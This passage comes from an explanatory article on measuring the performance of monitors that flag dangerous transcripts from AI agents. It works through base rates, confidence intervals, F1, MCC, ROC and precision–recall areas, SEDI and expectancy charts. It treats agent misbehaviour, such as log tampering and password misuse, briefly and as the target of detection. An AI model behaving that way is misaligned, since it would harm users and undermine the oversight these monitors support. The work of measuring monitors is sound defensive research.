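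The weak point is the 8% base rate, which is roughly the share of messages people send to chatbots that are malicious. The researchers acknowledge that this isn't the rate at which models misbehave, but they used it as the closest substitute. It is probably much too high for most agents, since the OpenAI simulation described earlier produced about six higher-severity flags per 10,000 tasks. At a base rate of 0.1%, none of the first three monitors in the table would reach 10% precision.

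GPT-5.4's perfect precision also needs a confidence interval. The model flagged none of the ethical plans, of which there were at least 500. If there were exactly 500, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 0.6% by the rule of three. Precision could then be as low as 91% at a base rate of 8%, and about 10% at 0.1%. The benchmark results therefore don't show whether, at the lower base rate, the model's flags would be nearly always right or wrong nine times in ten.

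In an October 2026 audit published in *SITO*, Tuzhykov (2026) tested Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service that scans messages for fraud, bullying and similar harms, on 2,332 invented messages and conversations. A company working for the service's vendor commissioned the study, and the vendor could correct factual errors but had no editorial control. Tuzhykov calculated precision at low base rates using the unfavourable end of each 95% interval, which is the lower limit for sensitivity and the upper limit for the false-positive rate. These are results for three of the six harms, in English.

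| Harm | Precision on the balanced set | At 1%, from the observed rates | At 1%, from the unfavourable limits | At 10%, from the unfavourable limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment fraud | 100% | 100% | 19.5% | 72.7% |
| Recruiting people to move stolen money | 98.2% | 36% | 12.8% | 61.8% |
| Manipulating people into giving up information or access | 95.7% | 18% | 8.3% | 49.9% |

The service raised no false alarms for payment fraud, but the test included fewer than 120 harmless messages, so its actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.2%. At that rate, and with a base rate of 1%, about four in five flags would be wrong.

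Using the worse limit of both intervals at once is more pessimistic than a 95% limit, but the choice of sensitivity affects the cautious precision far less than the number of harmless cases does. For payment fraud, using the observed sensitivity instead of its lower limit would raise the cautious precision only from 19.5% to 21%.

Tuzhykov used language models to generate the test messages and had them make most of the harmless ones closely resemble harmful ones, so the results may understate the service's performance on ordinary traffic. Across all languages, the service flagged 5.8% of the messages made by removing the harmful part of a harmful message, but none of the 99 everyday messages. Bayes' rule corrects only for the share of positive cases. If the harmless cases in deployment are easier or harder than those in the test, the false-positive rate will change and the recalculated precision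 will be wrong. Tuzhykov sensibly advises platforms to measure false alarms on their own traffic.

### The cautious version for the company's screen

Suppose the company has tested its screen on only 1,000 harmless transcripts and counted ten false alarms. The observed false-alarm rate is 1%, with a Wilson interval from 0.54% to 1.83%. If sensitivity is 90% and the base rate is 0.1%, precision is between about 5% and 14%, which means that between one in 21 and one in 7 flags is a real case.

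| Harmless cases tested | False alarms | Precision at a base rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1.6% to 34% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 4.7% to 14% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 6.9% to 9.9% |

Uncertainty about sensitivity again matters less. If the 90% sensitivity estimate came from only 20 dangerous transcripts, its lower limit would be 70%, and the lower end of the precision range for 1,000 harmless cases would fall from 4.7% to 3.7%. Testing more harmless cases usually improves the precision estimate more than testing more dangerous ones, and harmless cases are much easier to find.

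### When nobody knows the base rate

Once a screen is running and reviewers read its flags, they can measure precision directly as the fraction of flags that are real. The formula is for predicting precision before deployment or in a new setting. The base rate is usually a guess in those cases, so evaluators should report precision across a range of base rates.

| Base rate | False-positive rate 0.54% | 1% | 1.83% |
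|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 48% | 33% |
| 0.1% | 14% | 8.3% | 4.7% |
| 0.01% | 1.6% | 0.9% | 0.5% |

The range of base rates shouldn't be arbitrary. The National Research Council argued that rough limits are possible even for spies, because ten times as many as the press had reported would still be far fewer than 1% of security staff. If an agent doesn't misbehave in 1,000 realistic trial runs, the upper limit on its base rate is 0.3%, so precision would be at most about 21% with a false-positive rate of 1%. The lower limit may be zero, and if the agent never misbehaves, every flag will be false.

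Another way is to start from what the reviewers can tolerate and solve for the base rate:

p / (1 − p) = (f / s) × precision / (1 − precision)

If the company will accept up to 20 flags per real case, it needs a precision of at least 5%, which requires a base rate of at least 0.06%, or about one dangerous transcript in 1,700. People who disagree about the exact base rate may still agree on whether it is above 0.06%.

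The company can then compare the prediction with what its reviewers find. If it expected a precision of 8.3% and only 3% of the flags are real, dangerous transcripts may be about a third as common as it thought, the false-positive rate may be nearly three times as high as in the test, or sensitivity may have fallen. The total number of flags helps distinguish a higher false-positive rate from the other two explanations. A false-positive rate of nearly 3% would produce almost 3,000 flags per 100,000 transcripts, while a lower base rate or sensitivity would leave the total close to 1,000.

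## Choosing a summary number or chart

A team comparing twenty monitors can't easily rank them on four counts each, so it will want a single figure. The usual summary measures behave very differently when the outcome is rare. This table shows each one for the company's screen, with sensitivity fixed at 90% and the false-positive rate at 1%.

| Measure | Base rate 50% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
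| AUC | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| Area under the precision–recall curve | 0.995 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| F1 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Matthews coefficient (phi) | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Odds ratio | 891 | 891 | 891 | 891 | 891 |
| Tetrachoric correlation | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.79 |

(The two areas assume normally distributed scores, as before. The other measures need only the four counts.)

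AUC is the average sensitivity over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%. It is useful for comparing scores when nobody has chosen a threshold and the base rate is unknown. But about 99% of that average comes from false-positive rates above 1%, which are too high for the company to use.

The area under the precision–recall curve is the average precision over all levels of sensitivity. A screen that scores transcripts at random has an area equal to the base rate, so an area of 0.64 is excellent when one transcript in 1,000 is dangerous and poor when half are. This measure suits reviewers who read down a ranked list from the top, provided the test set has the same base rate as the real pool.

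F1 combines precision and sensitivity at one threshold. In terms of the four counts, it is

F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives)

In the example, F1 is 180/1,189, or 0.15. F1 gives a miss and a false alarm the same weight, so it suits problems where they do about equal harm. The variant F2 counts a miss as four false alarms, which raises the company's score to 0.30. Both scores still fall as the base rate falls.

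The odds ratio is the odds of danger among flagged transcripts (90 to 999) divided by the odds among passed ones (10 to 98,901). Oversampling positive cases doesn't change it on average, so it is convenient for comparing studies with different mixes of cases. It becomes infinite if the screen misses nothing or raises no false alarms.

The tetrachoric correlation estimates Pearson's r between two hidden, normally distributed variables, assuming that each yes-or-no variable comes from one of them. For the company, this assumes that every transcript has some degree of dangerousness, that the top 0.1% count as dangerous, and that the screen flags the top 1.089% on some measure of suspicion. A correlation of 0.88 between the two hidden variables would make 90 transcripts both dangerous and flagged.

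That assumption is reasonable if danger is a matter of degree, as when reviewers rate harm and call everything above some level dangerous, but less so for something an agent either did or didn't do. You can't test it with the four counts, because some correlation will always reproduce them exactly. The value falls from 0.99 to 0.79 because the example contains two separate groups of transcripts, with fewer in the dangerous group each time, rather than a single scale with a moving cutoff.

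### Better scores for more misses

Several of these measures also depend on the threshold in ways that make them poorly suited to a search for dangerous behaviour. The results below are for the company's screen at the four thresholds used earlier, with a base rate of 0.1%.

| False-positive rate | Missed, of 100 dangerous | F1 | Matthews coefficient | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 891 |
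| 1% | 10 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 891 |
| 0.1% | 30 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 2,300 |
| 0.01% | 54 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 8,400 |

All three measures are highest in the last row, where the screen misses more than half the dangerous transcripts. If the company chose its threshold to maximise F1, it would miss about 45 of the 100, and if it maximised the Matthews coefficient, it would miss about half. Ranking monitors by any of these measures would therefore favour teams that set strict thresholds, even if all the monitors were equally good.

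Averaging F1 over the two classes creates another problem. In *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls*, Ma, El Hachem and colleagues (2026) trained language models to classify transcripts from Lebanon's national suicide-prevention line, using the operators' risk assessments as labels. Their measures included macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for positive and negative calls.

A supervisor comparing models by macro-F1 alone couldn't tell which one would miss every suicidal caller. On the task of finding high-risk callers, 18 of the 60 test calls were positive, and a model that flagged nobody had a macro-F1 of 41%. On a second task, with a milder definition of risk, 39 of 75 calls were positive, and three models that flagged all or nearly all callers scored between 34% and 37%.

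The scores look closer than they would on the same task because they come from different ones. A model that flagged all 60 callers on the first task would have a macro-F1 of 23%, well below the 41% for flagging nobody. That ranking is wrong for a helpline, where Ma and colleagues consider missing a high-risk caller far worse than an unnecessary review. On the company's transcripts, flagging nothing would give a macro-F1 of 50%, flagging everything would give 0.1%, and the actual screen would get only 57%.

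Macro-F1 can also understate the difference between two useful models. The best model for English translations of the high-risk calls missed two of the 18 callers and raised six false alarms, for a macro-F1 of 85%. The best model for the Arabic originals missed six and raised three, for a macro-F1 of 81%. There were too few positive calls to establish which model is better, but a helpline would still want to know that one missed two callers and the other missed six. Ma and colleagues recommend reporting sensitivity and the precision–recall area alongside macro-F1.

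### Precision–recall curves or ROC curves

A ROC curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes, and AUC is the area under that curve. A precision–recall curve plots precision against sensitivity. Researchers disagree about which is better for rare events.

In *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) argue for precision and recall. They tested five programs that search for genes for microRNAs, small molecules that help regulate other genes. One test set, from a worm genome, had 111 real genes among 13,555 candidates, a base rate of 0.8%.

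| Program | AUC | Precision–recall area |
|---|---|---|
| RNAmicro | 0.886 | 0.054 |
| MiRFinder | 0.772 | 0.106 |

RNAmicro had the highest AUC of the five programs, but nearly all its predictions were wrong at every threshold. MiRFinder could find a quarter of the real genes with a precision of about 25%, or 28 real genes among roughly 110 candidates. A laboratory that could check only 110 candidates should prefer MiRFinder, even though RNAmicro has the higher AUC.

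Saito and Rehmsmeier also object to the way people read ROC plots. A false-positive rate of 16% looks small on the plot, but with 10,000 negatives it means 1,600 false alarms. For the company's screen, every threshold with a manageable number of false alarms falls within the leftmost hundredth of the plot. One remedy is to stretch that end of the axis. With the stretching function in their example, the first 1% of false-positive rates would take up about 7% of the width, although the right amount of stretching is hard to choose.

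McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the common belief that the area under the precision–recall curve is the better measure whenever positives are rare. They found 424 papers that made this claim. Of these, 167 cited no source for it, and another 135 cited only papers that hadn't made the claim.

Their main argument is about how much each area rises when a screen improves at different points in the ranking. Suppose a dangerous transcript ranks just below a harmless one, and a better screen swaps them. AUC rises by the same tiny amount wherever the swap happens, while the precision–recall area rises more if it happens near the top. In the company's case, moving the first dangerous transcript from second place to first would raise the precision–recall area by 0.005. Moving the 90th dangerous transcript up one place from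 1,089th would raise it by about 6,600 times less.

This preference for the top of the ranking doesn't come from rarity. Saito and Rehmsmeier simulated two classifiers with the same AUC, one that does best among the highest scores and the other among the lowest. Their score distributions give these results for 1,000 positives and 10,000 negatives.

| | Best at the top | Best at the bottom |
|---|---|---|
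| AUC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Precision–recall area | 0.51 | 0.23 |
| Sensitivity at a 1% false-positive rate | 32% | 4% |
| False alarms when it catches 50% of positives | 600 | 1,600 |
| False alarms when it catches 90% of positives | 6,600 | 4,400 |

With equal numbers of positives and negatives, the first classifier would still have the larger precision–recall area, 0.84 against 0.74. This supports McDermott and colleagues. The second classifier is the better choice for someone who must catch 90% of positives, whatever the base rate.

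But their practical advice is less convincing for a monitor. They recommend AUC when misses are especially harmful, because the threshold will probably be low and errors near the top of the ranking won't matter. The company can't set a low threshold even then, because its reviewers can read only about 1,000 harmless transcripts a month. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the first classifier catches eight times as many positives as the second, although their AUCs are equal. The better choice depends on whether the company has to keep false alarms below a limit or sensitivity above one. It can compare the classifiers directly at that limit, without using the area under either curve.

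McDermott and colleagues also object that, when the pool contains several groups, the precision–recall area tends to rise more when the ranking improves in whichever group has more positives, because most of the high scores come from that group. In a simulation, they gave one group a base rate of 5% and another 1%, then repeatedly picked the best of 15 random reshufflings of the scores. Picking by AUC improved the ranking within both groups, while picking by the precision–recall area improved it in the 5% group and made it worse in the 1% group. Their results with real data were mixed where the groups had similar base rates, and the effect grew as the base rates diverged. A team that tunes its monitor on the precision–recall area could therefore neglect log tampering if it is much rarer than password misuse.

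Much of the dispute is about the area under a curve rather than the curve itself. At a known base rate, each point on the ROC curve corresponds to exactly one point on the precision–recall curve, so the two contain the same information. The precision–recall curve is easier for reviewers to use because it shows the share of their alerts that will be real. McDermott and colleagues accept that it is useful for this, and mainly criticise using the area under it to choose between models.

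### Should the Matthews coefficient be the standard?

Chicco and Jurman (2023), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC*, would use the Matthews coefficient as the standard instead of either area, because it is high only if sensitivity, specificity, precision and negative predictive value (the share of passed cases that are harmless) are all high. ROC AUC leaves out precision and negative predictive value.

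A high coefficient does guarantee that all four rates are high, because its square can't exceed any of them. A coefficient of 0.9, for example, means that each rate is at least 81%. The complaint about AUC is illustrated by the company's screen, which has an AUC of 0.995 but a precision of 8.3%.

Chicco and Jurman's weaker complaint is that the area under a ROC curve counts bad results, where sensitivity is below 50% and the false-positive rate is above 50%. These results occupy a square with an area of 0.25. Any screen that catches at least half the positives at a false-positive rate of 50% has this whole square under its curve, so the square can't affect the ranking of reasonable screens.

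A low Matthews coefficient is also much less informative than a high one. The company's screen does well on three of the four rates, and only its low precision brings its coefficient down to 0.27. The alternative screen described earlier scored slightly higher, at 0.29, even though it missed 90 of the 100 dangerous transcripts. To reach 0.9 with its present sensitivity, the company's screen could raise only about ten false alarms among 99,900 harmless transcripts, a hundredth of the current number. Few monitors would meet that standard, and a company doesn't need one that does if it can review 11 false alarms for each dangerous transcript caught.

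The other main objection to the coefficient is that it depends on the base rate, as shown earlier. In *Extremal Dependence Indices*, Ferro and Stephenson (2011) argue that a weather forecasting system doesn't affect how many storms occur, so the number of storms shouldn't affect its score. They call a measure independent of the base rate if it can be calculated from sensitivity and the false-positive rate alone. The Matthews coefficient and F1 don't meet this definition.

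Saito and Rehmsmeier see the same dependence on the base rate as useful. They compare a classifier tested on 10 positives and 10 negatives with one tested on 5 positives and 15 negatives. Both have a sensitivity of 60% and a false-positive rate of 40%, but the Matthews coefficient falls from 0.20 to 0.17, F1 from 0.60 to 0.43 and precision from 60% to 33%. They want a measure to fall when positives are rarer, because users will find that more of the positive predictions are wrong. They prefer precision to the other two measures because its meaning is obvious.

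Whether a measure should change with the base rate depends on its purpose. A measure that does change can describe the alerts a team will receive, if the evaluator calculates it at the team's own base rate. But the change makes it harder to track a monitor over time or compare results from different test sets. Neither purpose requires the Matthews coefficient, since precision describes the alerts more plainly and the two error rates can be used for tracking and comparison.

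*The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy* (Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman, 2021) also ranks the MCC above "bookmaker informedness", another name for Peirce's score, which is sensitivity minus the false-positive rate. The company's screen has a Peirce's score of 0.89 at every base rate.

The coefficient also needs a threshold, and the 2023 paper follows the convention of flagging anything with an estimated probability of at least 0.5. If the company's scores were accurate probabilities, it would miss 54 of the 100 dangerous transcripts under this rule and get a coefficient of 0.61, as in the last row of the threshold table. Chicco and Jurman gave more cautious advice in an earlier paper, *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*. They recommended checking both the ROC area and the precision–recall area when no threshold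 applies.

### What weather forecasters built

Weather forecasters have a further difficulty with rare events, because rarer rainfall totals are also more extreme and harder to predict. As forecasters raise the amount of rain that counts as an event, sensitivity usually falls towards zero, and so do many of the scores calculated from it. Ferro and Stephenson distinguish this from dependence on the base rate, because the events themselves become harder to predict. The company would have the same difficulty if it narrowed "dangerous" to the most severe incidents and these were harder to detect.

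The indices measure how fast performance declines as an event becomes rarer. Suppose forecasters always predict as many events as occur, and the event becomes ten times rarer. The number of correctly predicted events falls tenfold if the forecasts are perfect, but a hundredfold if they are random, because random forecasts also become ten times rarer and match events only by chance. The indices convert the rate of decline into a number that is 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for random ones. For six years of rainfall forecasts at Eskdalemuir in Scotland, the value settled near two-thirds for heavy rain, which means that correct predictions fall about sixteenfold when the event becomes ten times rarer.

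The symmetric version uses only sensitivity (s) and the false-positive rate (f):

SEDI = (ln f − ln s − ln(1 − f) + ln(1 − s)) / (ln f + ln s + ln(1 − f) + ln(1 − s))

For the company's screen, the index is −6.79/−7.02, or 0.97, at any base rate. The numerator is minus the logarithm of the odds ratio, so the index is a rescaled odds ratio that stays between −1 and 1.

Ferro and Stephenson insist that forecasters first adjust the threshold so that the number of forecast events equals the number that occur. The company would have to raise its threshold until the screen flagged only 100 transcripts. About 60 of those would be dangerous, and the index would be 0.89. The 0.89 measures how well the scores could pick out the 100 most dangerous transcripts, but the company deliberately flags eleven times as many. The unadjusted 0.97 describes the screen in use, but without the adjustment the index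 has no clear interpretation for very rare events.

The index is also undefined if any of the four counts is zero, so an evaluator couldn't calculate it for a screen that caught 20 out of 20 dangerous transcripts. And it makes large differences in misses look small. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a screen with 70% sensitivity scores 0.88 and one with 97% sensitivity scores 0.99, although the first misses ten times as many cases.

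Forecasters use the Symmetric Extremal Dependency Index. ECMWF, the European weather centre, notes its use in checking British and European rainfall forecasts, and *Evaluation of SPC Outlooks using the Symmetric Extremal Dependency Index* (Hitchens and Brooks, 2014) applies it to American severe storm outlooks. For a monitor of AI agents, the index would be most useful for tracking one screen's performance as the definition of danger gets stricter. It would be a poor headline figure, because few readers would know what a score of 0.97 means and most would think it was nearly perfect.

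### Expectancy charts

When the reader has to decide what to do with each flagged case, a small chart is better than any of these numbers. Allred describes the expectancy chart, which personnel psychologists use to present a test's results to employers. It divides scores into bands and shows the share of people in each band who succeeded.

One of her invented tests has a validity coefficient of .52, and its chart shows that 79% of people in the top band succeed, compared with 14% in the bottom band. For a test with a coefficient of .19, the figures are 67% and 41%. An employer can use these percentages without knowing what a correlation is. The charts also show a difference between the two tests described earlier that share a coefficient of .65, because everyone in the top four bands succeeds for one test but not for the other.

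For the company's screen, the chart shows the share of transcripts in each score band that are dangerous. The bands use the four thresholds from the earlier table, and scores are in standard deviations above the average for harmless transcripts.

| Score | Transcripts | Dangerous | Share dangerous | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.72 or more | 56 | 46 | 82% | 70% to 90% |
| 3.09 to 3.72 | 114 | 24 | 21% | 15% to 29% |
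| 2.33 to 3.09 | 919 | 20 | 2.2% | 1.4% to 3.3% |
| 1.28 to 2.33 | 9,000 | 9 | 0.1% | 0.05% to 0.2% |
| Below 1.28 | 89,911 | 1 | 0.001% | 0.0002% to 0.006% |

The screen's overall precision is 8.3%, but precision differs greatly among the top three bands, which are the ones it flags. None of the single figures would help the company decide how to respond to each band. It might stop an agent automatically when the agent's score is in the top band, since most of those alerts are real, and have a person read alerts from the second band the same day. The third band produces the 45 false alarms per catch calculated earlier, and a manager can decide whether checking them is worth the time.

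Missing cases also distort expectancy charts less than they do correlations. In Allred's first example, dropping people with low test scores cuts the coefficient from .52 to .39, and a higher cutoff cuts it to .28, but the success rates in the remaining bands don't change. If the company deleted all its flagged transcripts, the correlation would fall from 0.11 to 0.02, as calculated earlier, but the bottom two rows of the chart would stay the same and the top three would be visibly empty.

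The usual ways of choosing bands don't work well when positives are few. Allred suggests bands that cover equal ranges of scores or contain equal numbers of people. If the company divided its transcripts into ten equal groups, about 99 of the 100 dangerous ones would fall in the top group. The chart would then show one band at 1% and nine near zero, and would no longer show the 82%. The bands need to be narrow at the top and wide below, and the evaluator should fix them before seeing the outcomes.

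Each band also needs enough dangerous cases to give a usable percentage. With 20 dangerous transcripts instead of 100, the top band would contain 11 transcripts, about nine of them dangerous, and the interval would run from 52% to 95%. The second and third bands would have four or five dangerous transcripts each, the fourth about two and the bottom one probably none. Two or three bands would be enough for a sample that small, with the counts printed beside the percentages.

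The shares in the lower bands depend on a random audit of unflagged transcripts. Like precision, the share in every band changes with the base rate. If dangerous behaviour became ten times rarer and the screen stayed the same, the share in the top band would fall from 82% to about 32%, and stopping agents automatically at that score might no longer make sense.
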